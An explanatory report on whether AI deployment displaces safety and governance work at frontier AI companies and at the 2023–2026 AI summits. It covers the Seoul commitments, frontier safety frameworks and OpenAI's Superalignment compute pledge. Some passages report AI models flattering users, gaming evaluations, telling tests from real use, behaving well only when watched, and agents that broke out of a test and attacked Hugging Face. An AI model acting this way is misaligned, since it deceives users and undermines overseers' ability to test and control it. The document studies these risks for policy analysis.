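# Safety, Governance and Deployment on the Agendas of AI Companies and International AI Summits, 2023 to 2026

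## What safety, governance and deployment mean, and what crowding out would look like

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published policies on how they will prevent serious harm. In that time hundreds of millions of people have started to use those systems, and governments have met at a series of international summits to discuss the dangers and uses of AI. Critics argue that the push to get AI into use takes money, staff and political attention away from safety and governance. Others reply that rules take effect only where people use AI, or that sales pay for safety research and researchers learn from real use what goes wrong. The dispute concerns both company strategy and summit agendas, which are controlled by different people.

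### Who decides

At the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, executives and the board decide how much to spend on safety research, when a model is ready for release and who gets access to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. Most of what developers did to manage risk was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. Bengio and colleagues add that developers bear only part of the harm their systems might cause, which weakens their incentive to invest in protecting everyone else.

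Each summit's host government sets its agenda. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits and found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities, with no constant theme across the series. They describe the series as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building, without the authority to make decisions. In a July 2026 update, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that hosts still set the agendas and that the series still had no permanent secretariat.

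| Summit | Host | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 21–22 May 2024 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France | February 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 |
| Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) |

The Seoul dates come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, and the Geneva dates from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). For New Delhi, Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* gives 20 February as the last day, while CPPR, an Indian policy institute, gives the 21st. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva meeting and host the one after it. The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety falls outside the series.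 The prime minister of Barbados and the UN Secretary-General co-chaired it in November 2026, according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

### A hospital buys an AI tool

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to real use, as when a hospital ward switches on a program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The term also covers a company running an AI system only for its own staff. *Safety* is the work of preventing serious harm from misuse, accident or loss of human control. On the ward, that mostly means checking that the program detects real cases without raising too many false alarms. *Governance* is the rules, roles, tests, audits and accountability that determine how people may build and use AI. At the hospital, it covers who approves the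 purchase, who answers for a missed case and who has the authority to switch the program off.

Some of that governance happens outside the hospital. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how US agencies divide this work. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI devices before they reach the market. Another office certifies health-record software and requires disclosures about predictive tools. The Medicare and Medicaid agency influences adoption through payment rules, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims. No single agency follows a tool from approval through its years of use.

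Deployment is easy to confuse with implementation and diffusion. *Implementation* is the practical work of fitting a system into an organisation: procurement, testing on local data, access rights, staff training and monitoring. *Diffusion* is the spread of AI use across firms, public services and countries.

A hospital can deploy a tool and skip much of the implementation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* lists three checks a hospital can run whether the tool comes from its records supplier, another vendor or its own staff: accuracy on its own data, bias, and monitoring after installation. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, report that of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, only 61% evaluated accuracy locally and only 44% assessed bias. As an example of what a local check can catch, they cite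 a sepsis model from the records supplier Epic that scored 0.63 in outside validation, far below its advertised performance. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and random guessing would score 0.5.

The same terms apply at frontier AI companies, where the stakes are higher. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests and safeguards were safety work, the release was deployment, and governance was any rule that made the release depend on that safety work.

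### Three positions

The crowding-out charge is easiest to see at the summits. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, saw "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation" in Paris and New Delhi, and pointed to the summits' names, which went from "safety" to "action" to "impact". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise found only a cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims in the leaked Paris draft. Against companies, the charge is that product launches pull researchers, computing power and executives' time away from safety work. Not everyone accepts that a wider agenda must crowd out safety. Ahead of Paris, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* noted that safety remained a core part of the programme, in a track called "Trust", and that a larger event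 might bring the series more international attention.

A different view is that governance operates through implementation. A principle has no effect until someone builds it into a test, a release decision or a purchasing rule, so time spent on deployment is partly time spent on governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that companies are already moving from principles and voluntary commitments toward specific requirements in research, model evaluation, deployment decisions and operations. For hospitals, *Employing AI-driven predictive analytics to enhance patient outcomes and streamline healthcare processes* similarly calls ethical governance "a core implementation requirement". The hospital figures above suggest that this view is weakest where busy organisations skip implementation. Careful testing of a hospital's sepsis tool also doesn't show whether a frontier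 model could help someone make a weapon.

The remaining position is that deployment funds safety and informs it. Customers' money buys the chips and pays the salaries that safety research needs, though having revenue doesn't oblige a company to spend it on safety. The claim that deployment informs safety has better support. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing before release can miss dangerous capabilities. Monitoring after release and incident reports add evidence that laboratory tests lack. A critic can reply that if tests before release have become less reliable, each release is riskier.

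### Displacement, dilution and mutual support

"Crowding out" can mean either displacement or dilution. *Displacement*, the stronger claim, means that more emphasis on deployment causes an absolute fall in the resources or attention that safety and governance receive. *Dilution* means that those resources grow, but more slowly than everything else, so their share falls. The opposite of crowding out is *mutual support*, where deployment leads to more or better safety and governance than there would have been without it.

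Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute (the chips, software and data centres that AI development runs on) and uses 10 of them for safety. A few years later it has 400 units and uses 20 for safety. The amount has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5% because compute for everything else grew from 90 units to 380. Keeping the share at 10% would have taken 40 units. If the laboratory had instead cut safety to 8 units, the amount would have fallen too, and one could start to ask whether other work had displaced safety.

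Both sides can cite these figures truthfully. The laboratory can say it has doubled its compute for safety, while a critic can say it has halved the priority it gives to safety. Someone who believes in mutual support can add that, without the products that paid for the growth, the laboratory would still have 100 units of compute, with 10 for safety.

Their underlying disagreement is about how much safety work is needed. If the job is a fixed set of tests on each new model, 20 units cover twice as much of it as 10, and the share hardly matters. If the job grows with the models' power, the number of users and the ways to misuse the models, 20 units may cover less of it than 10 once did. The compute figures can't settle this because they measure only how much effort goes into safety. My example also makes summits look easier to expand than they are, because part of their budget is time. A host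 can add tracks and side events but can't quadruple the hours that heads of government spend in a room, so a new subject can push an old one out of those hours even when the event as a whole grows.

### What counts as evidence

Some evidence about priorities is much stronger than other evidence, and it can reasonably be ranked by what an organisation gives up or risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary losses for backing down. By that standard, words in a text are the weakest evidence, followed by pledges, then budgets and staff. The strongest is what an organisation does when safety and a launch conflict.

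A company can publish a statement without changing what it does. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the theory of signalling games to argue that a statement of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own, because such statements would first have to reliably accompany ethical conduct. Similarly, the number of times "safety" appears in a summit declaration is useful evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but shows very little about what they did afterwards.

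A pledge is a bit stronger, because breaking it can embarrass whoever made it, but only if outsiders can tell. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested 16 companies on eight commitments that they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. But the White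 House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was keeping them.

Budgets and staff are harder to fake, because money and people assigned to safety can't also go to a product. But a company chooses what to label as safety, and the laboratory example shows that the conclusion can reverse depending on whether one measures the amount or the share.

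The best evidence of a company's priorities is what it does when a product is ready but raises a safety concern. Delay costs revenue and helps rivals, so a decision to delay is stronger evidence that the company prioritizes safety than any policy document. Such cases are rare, however, and outsiders often hear of them only from the company, which may have had other reasons to wait. Summits provide almost no evidence of this kind because they have no products to delay and the attending governments control the budgets. Arguments about summit agendas therefore rest mostly on texts and pledges.

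### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing the agendas of 2023 and 2026 can't establish that deployment displaced safety, because so much else changed between those years. The host changed with almost every summit. The guest list grew from 28 participants at Bletchley to the more than 90 countries that Velasco and colleagues expected in Paris. The United Nations set up its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so some of the discussion of safety may have moved there. To show displacement, one would need to know what the agenda would have been without the turn to deployment.

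It is also hard to tell whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The pledge may have worked, or large firms with well-staffed safety teams may have planned to do these things anyway and had no reason not to sign early. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that others can judge whether the pledge changed anything. In hospitals, a shortage of money can look like haste. Bielick and colleagues note that well-resourced health systems evaluate their tools more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. A rural hospital that skips the bias check may have nobody who can run it.

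Better evidence would show safety and deployment being traded off directly, such as a memo reassigning chips from a safety team to a launch, or a launch delayed because a model failed a test. For summits, the closest substitute is to compare meetings with the same host, which the series barely allows. The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul one, and the two meetings had the same 28 participants and the same format. That fits the idea that hosts matter more than any general drift toward deployment, but it is one pair of meetings, six months apart.

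## 2023 to 2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits put safety first

Until 2023 the British government planned to regulate how AI was used. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a July 2022 policy paper in which ministers wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Existing regulators would each oversee AI in their own sector. ChatGPT came out later that year and exposed a gap in the plan. The same general-purpose model can draft a medical letter and a phishing email, so no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. The government responded by founding an institute to study the risks and hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it did not pass a law on how companies develop frontier AI.

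### Why the first summit covered only frontier AI

The UK government set five objectives for the Bletchley summit. Four concerned frontier safety: a shared understanding of the risks, international collaboration, measures for individual organisations, and joint research. The fifth concerned the benefits of AI and treated safe development as the way to get them. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the reasons for this focus: companies were about to release considerably more powerful models, participants saw a "narrow window" for action, and governments had only a patchy understanding of what such models could do.

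About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models, plus narrower systems with equally harmful capabilities. The signatories expected "serious, even catastrophic" harm could come from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" to test them and take other safety measures, but only "encourage"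 companies to explain how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

Safety took up most of the Bletchley agenda, but it was not governments' only concern. The declaration opens with the benefits of AI for health, education, food security and clean energy. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and nobody at the summit committed to slowing deployment.

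The countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He and his colleagues were still producing it in 2026.

### Testing by governments, and the first safety institutes

On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, discussed who should test new models. It consisted of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the European Union, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

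In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the outcome, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate the frontier models companies develop in their countries. The tests should look for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society, both before and after deployment. Governments would share the results with countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely.

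The wording is soft. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on it. The chair's summary, published the same day, is firmer, stating that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do this work. The institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024, and companies at the summit promised to let it test models before deployment, though no law required them to. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the institute access to their systems had not yet done so. The report covers only the first six months after the summit, but it shows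 how much the institute depended on goodwill. When Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough, officials answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

In Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union declared that they wanted an international network of such institutes. They said the institutes might share test methods, data sets, records of harms and incidents, and information about models. This too was a statement of intent, with no budget or timetable.

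### Present harms and absent countries

Delegates at Bletchley had questioned the narrow agenda. Some argued that existing harms deserved the same urgency as hypothetical ones, because disinformation, bias and AI-enabled crime "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". Others pointed out that developing countries often lack the means to build AI but will live with its effects. The guest list partly supports their concern, as three of the 28 countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile).

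This was itself a crowding-out charge, with frontier safety accused of displacing other kinds of safety and governance.

The organisers replied that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on present ones. They pointed to other bodies dealing with present harms, including the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7, which had projects on disinformation. They said the new institute would study social harms such as bias as well as extreme risks. Britain and its partners also announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

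That is a reasonable answer about present harms, since a government can pursue a treaty in one forum and model testing in another. It is weaker on representation, because the countries that agreed to the testing plan were all rich and other countries had no say in which risks the tests would cover.

### Seoul adds innovation and inclusivity

The Seoul summit's organisers added innovation and inclusivity to safety in the title of the leaders' declaration, and the leaders called the three "interrelated goals". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and a longer statement that ministers agreed the next day. Under innovation, the ministers said they would support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and give small firms better access to AI resources. Under inclusivity, they promised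 AI education and joint research with developing countries. Deployment was therefore on the summit agenda nine months before the Paris summit, although safety still came first and took up the longest part of the ministers' text.

Few new countries signed the Seoul statements, despite the new goal of inclusivity. The leaders' declaration was signed by the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed testing at Bletchley. The ministers' statement was signed by 27 countries and the European Union. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in person and joined the discussions on safety.

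### What the companies promised

The most specific outcome was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted on the first day in Seoul. At Bletchley, some participants had suggested that governments presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, so that it would have to pass "gates" before deployment. The commitments contain gates of a kind, but each company defines its own and decides whether its model has passed.

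The 16 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. In February 2025 the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page to add 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, bringing the total to 20.

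*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in the policy archive AGORA, sets out a sequence of steps. Biological weapons are a convenient example of a risk, though each company largely chooses which risks to consider.

1. **Set a threshold.** The company decides what level of risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains why, with specific examples. It might pick the point at which a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen.
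2. **Test against it.** The company assesses the model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also monitors how close the model is to the threshold.
3. **Add safeguards.** If the model reaches the threshold, the company follows a process that it has set out in advance. It might train the model to refuse certain requests and tighten security around the weights. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.
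4. **Stop if the safeguards aren't enough.** "In the extreme", the company will not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.
5. **Publish.** The company puts all this into a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and explains what part outsiders play in checking it.

The fourth step is the one that could cost a company money, but the text leaves companies a good deal of discretion in reaching it. Governments give input on thresholds "as appropriate", companies may withhold sensitive commercial details, and their approaches "may evolve" as long as they give public reasons. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied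 by other regulatory measures".

### Who published a framework

The deadline for publishing the safety policies promised at Seoul was the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted three developers with detailed policies of this kind in August 2024 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). An early version of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had 11 companies with a published policy, though xAI's was a draft and NVIDIA had nothing yet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) put the count at 12 by May 2025, and METR's list still had 12 that December.

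| Record by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

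Sixty percent of the signatories kept their promise, if publishing any kind of framework counts as keeping it. The share is lower under a stricter standard. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and concluded that most of them, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. So are Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, which is American. Some of the six companies in that row were still behind nearly 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

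### What the frameworks leave out

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these are harsh marks for a young field, and the companies had not promised in Seoul to meet the standards of the nuclear industry. It may be fairer to compare the companies with the best of their peers' current practices. A company that adopted the best of these on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

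Several of the gaps are in areas where the companies had made promises. The Seoul text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing stopping, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Some measured their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Plans for preventing loss of control, one of the two main dangers in the Bletchley Declaration, mostly consisted of open research questions.

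The companies' internal oversight was also weak. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and the companies' practices may be better or worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that an independent reviewer check. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

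The 2026 index reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. No company's safety framework scored above a B-minus, and the institute criticized the lack of numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority. The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute took its indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the 2025 scores. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, so the fourth step of the Seoul sequence was weaker in 2026 than the number of published frameworks suggests.

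### The thresholds that governments were to define

In Seoul, government ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without safeguards. They said a model might cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

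The Paris summit ended without an agreed risk threshold. A month later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) noted that there was "currently no consensus or clear framework" for what counts as an acceptable level of risk. METR was describing the field in general, not checking whether ministers had agreed on a threshold, but it would probably have mentioned one if they had. Companies were still setting their own thresholds in mid-2026, when the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

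Governments did more to act on another idea from Bletchley, that voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Violations will be hardest to prove against the companies with the vaguest frameworks, so companies have little reason to write precise ones.

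## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety, and the case for learning by releasing

Four months before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a new team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of its compute to the problem. Most voluntary commitments from this period concern policies and procedures, but this one concerned a resource that OpenAI's products also needed. The pledge is therefore a good test of the crowding-out charge, although its wording makes the result hard to interpret.

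### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI warned that AI much smarter than humans could arrive that decade and might even lead to human extinction. The usual way of training models relied on people rating their answers, and OpenAI reasoned that people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than they were. It therefore announced a team that would try to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), would lead the team.

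OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to safety over four years. The South China Morning Post reported this as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, and many readers understood it that way. But "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had already secured, so the amount would not grow with the company's total. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in July 2023, sets 20 aside for safety, and then doubles its total every year. By July 2027, the 20 units would be 1.25% of its compute. The announcement also didn't make clear whether safety work would get all 20 units for the full four years, or one year's use of them spread over the four, which comes to 5 units at a time.

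| Year starting in July | Total compute | Safety's share with 20 units running | Safety's share with 5 units running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, the company would spend 5.3% of its compute on safety in the first case and 1.3% in the second. Either share would fit the pledge's wording. Someone who had expected 20% of all its compute would see dilution, even though the company had kept its promise.

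The doubling is hypothetical, but OpenAI's compute has grown a great deal. Goldman (2025) described OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker AMD for roughly six gigawatts of computing power, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate, and The Next Web later put OpenAI's total compute commitments at $600 billion. The announcement did not give OpenAI's total compute in July 2023, so outsiders can't work out the real share. Still, a fifth of all the compute a leading AI company owned or had contracted for would have been a large budget for one research problem.

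### The team breaks up

Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike's whole statement, posted on Tuesday 14 May, was "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). That Friday he explained why in a series of posts on X. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, according to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research.

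The pledge, the departures and Leike's complaint are on the public record, but the more damaging account of how OpenAI allocated its compute comes from anonymous sources. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got far less through the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

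The sources had a plausible reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Anonymity still makes it harder for readers to judge whether a source has a grudge, which is a concern here because OpenAI had just disbanded the team these people were defending. Leike's public complaint supports their claim that compute was short, but not their claim about the size of the shortfall.

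The sources also disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the shortage existed from the start. If the five are right, the power struggle may explain part of the shortage, and products may explain less of it than Leike thought.

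None of Kahn's sources said what OpenAI did with the compute it refused to the team. OpenAI might have used it to run ChatGPT, or to train larger models, which leads to products but is not itself deployment. The evidence that safety research was denied compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that deployment was the reason.

Kahn counted at least six safety staff from other teams who had also left in the preceding months, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that the company had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as smart as any person. The departures were a loss to OpenAI but not always to the field, since Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, within weeks and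 continued working on alignment there.

### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators left out the words "to date", which had made the pledge a fixed amount.

In its reply to US lawmakers, OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. The letter gave no figure for how much compute OpenAI had used so far. Altman restated the commitment on X the next day (NDTV, 2024).

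The original announcement partly supports this reading. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for one problem, controlling systems much smarter than people, and described its existing work on making ChatGPT safer as additional. If OpenAI now counts any safety work toward the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep.

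Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain that it broke its pledge. The four years run until July 2027, and one of Kahn's sources said the team was never told how the 20% would be calculated, so OpenAI could have planned to spend 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. The team probably got much less than its members and the public had reason to expect. There would be much less dispute if OpenAI had pledged a yearly amount and published how it was used.

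### The case for learning by releasing

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's posts by calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" and wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future, more powerful models safe.

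OpenAI calls the wider approach *iterative deployment*. The company releases a model, often to a small group first, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what it can, and applies the lessons to the next model. Altman argued for this in a February 2023 essay, before the Superalignment team existed. In his view, releasing a series of gradually stronger systems was safer than building a very powerful one in private and then releasing it, because people, governments and institutions would have time to adapt.

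Releasing a model can reveal faults that testers miss, partly because the public holds far more conversations with it than testers do. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of every million, testers who hold 10,000 ordinary conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public holds ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day, and a company that is looking for it could find the fault within days. Expert testers who hunt for faults have better odds, but they can't think of everything that millions of people will try.

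Some evidence also supports the claim about adaptation. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the British government hosted a summit on frontier AI, even though it still planned to leave regulation to existing regulators. A research paper about an unreleased model probably would not have had the same effect. But ChatGPT's success also encouraged other companies to release competing products quickly, which leaves society less time to adapt to each one.

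Leike's concerns were also practical. In a 2023 interview, he said the problem to solve was how to align the next generation of models, which he thought substantially easier than aligning a vastly smarter system. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the departures, he wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact. A company that learns by releasing needs all three, so much of the quarrel was about how much effort OpenAI should put into making iterative deployment safe.

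The team had also shown that research can be empirical without a release. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system smarter than themselves.

### Which harms release can catch

Iterative deployment works best on faults that are common, easy to notice and easy to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because people in a small trial had liked it. Data from real use often measures what people like, which includes flattery.

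Learning by releasing is much weaker for rare and catastrophic harms. A company can accept ten rude answers a day while it finds a fault, but not ten usable sets of instructions for making a pathogen. Monitoring may also miss a harm that few users cause. The senators asked OpenAI how large a risk would have to become before its monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it, which is the right question for anyone who relies on learning after release. How far a company can correct a mistake also depends on how it released the model. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back.

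Even before a model is released, a thief can steal its weights, and the model can do damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including one in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Releasing a model in stages can't prevent this kind of accident, because it can happen without any customer having the model. By the time it occurs, the company may have little chance to correct it.

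The most serious problem for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's own argument for the Superalignment team. Learning from use requires somebody to notice that an answer or action was bad. If people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, the feedback becomes less informative as the models improve, and a model may look safe only because it behaves well while people are watching. Defenders can answer that no company will jump from today's models to superintelligence in one step, and that people can use each generation of AI to help check the next, which was also part of the Superalignment plan. This is a reasonable hope if the steps are small and the checking keeps up, but it still requires OpenAI to do research before release, with compute that its products could use.

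### How OpenAI has stated the doctrine since

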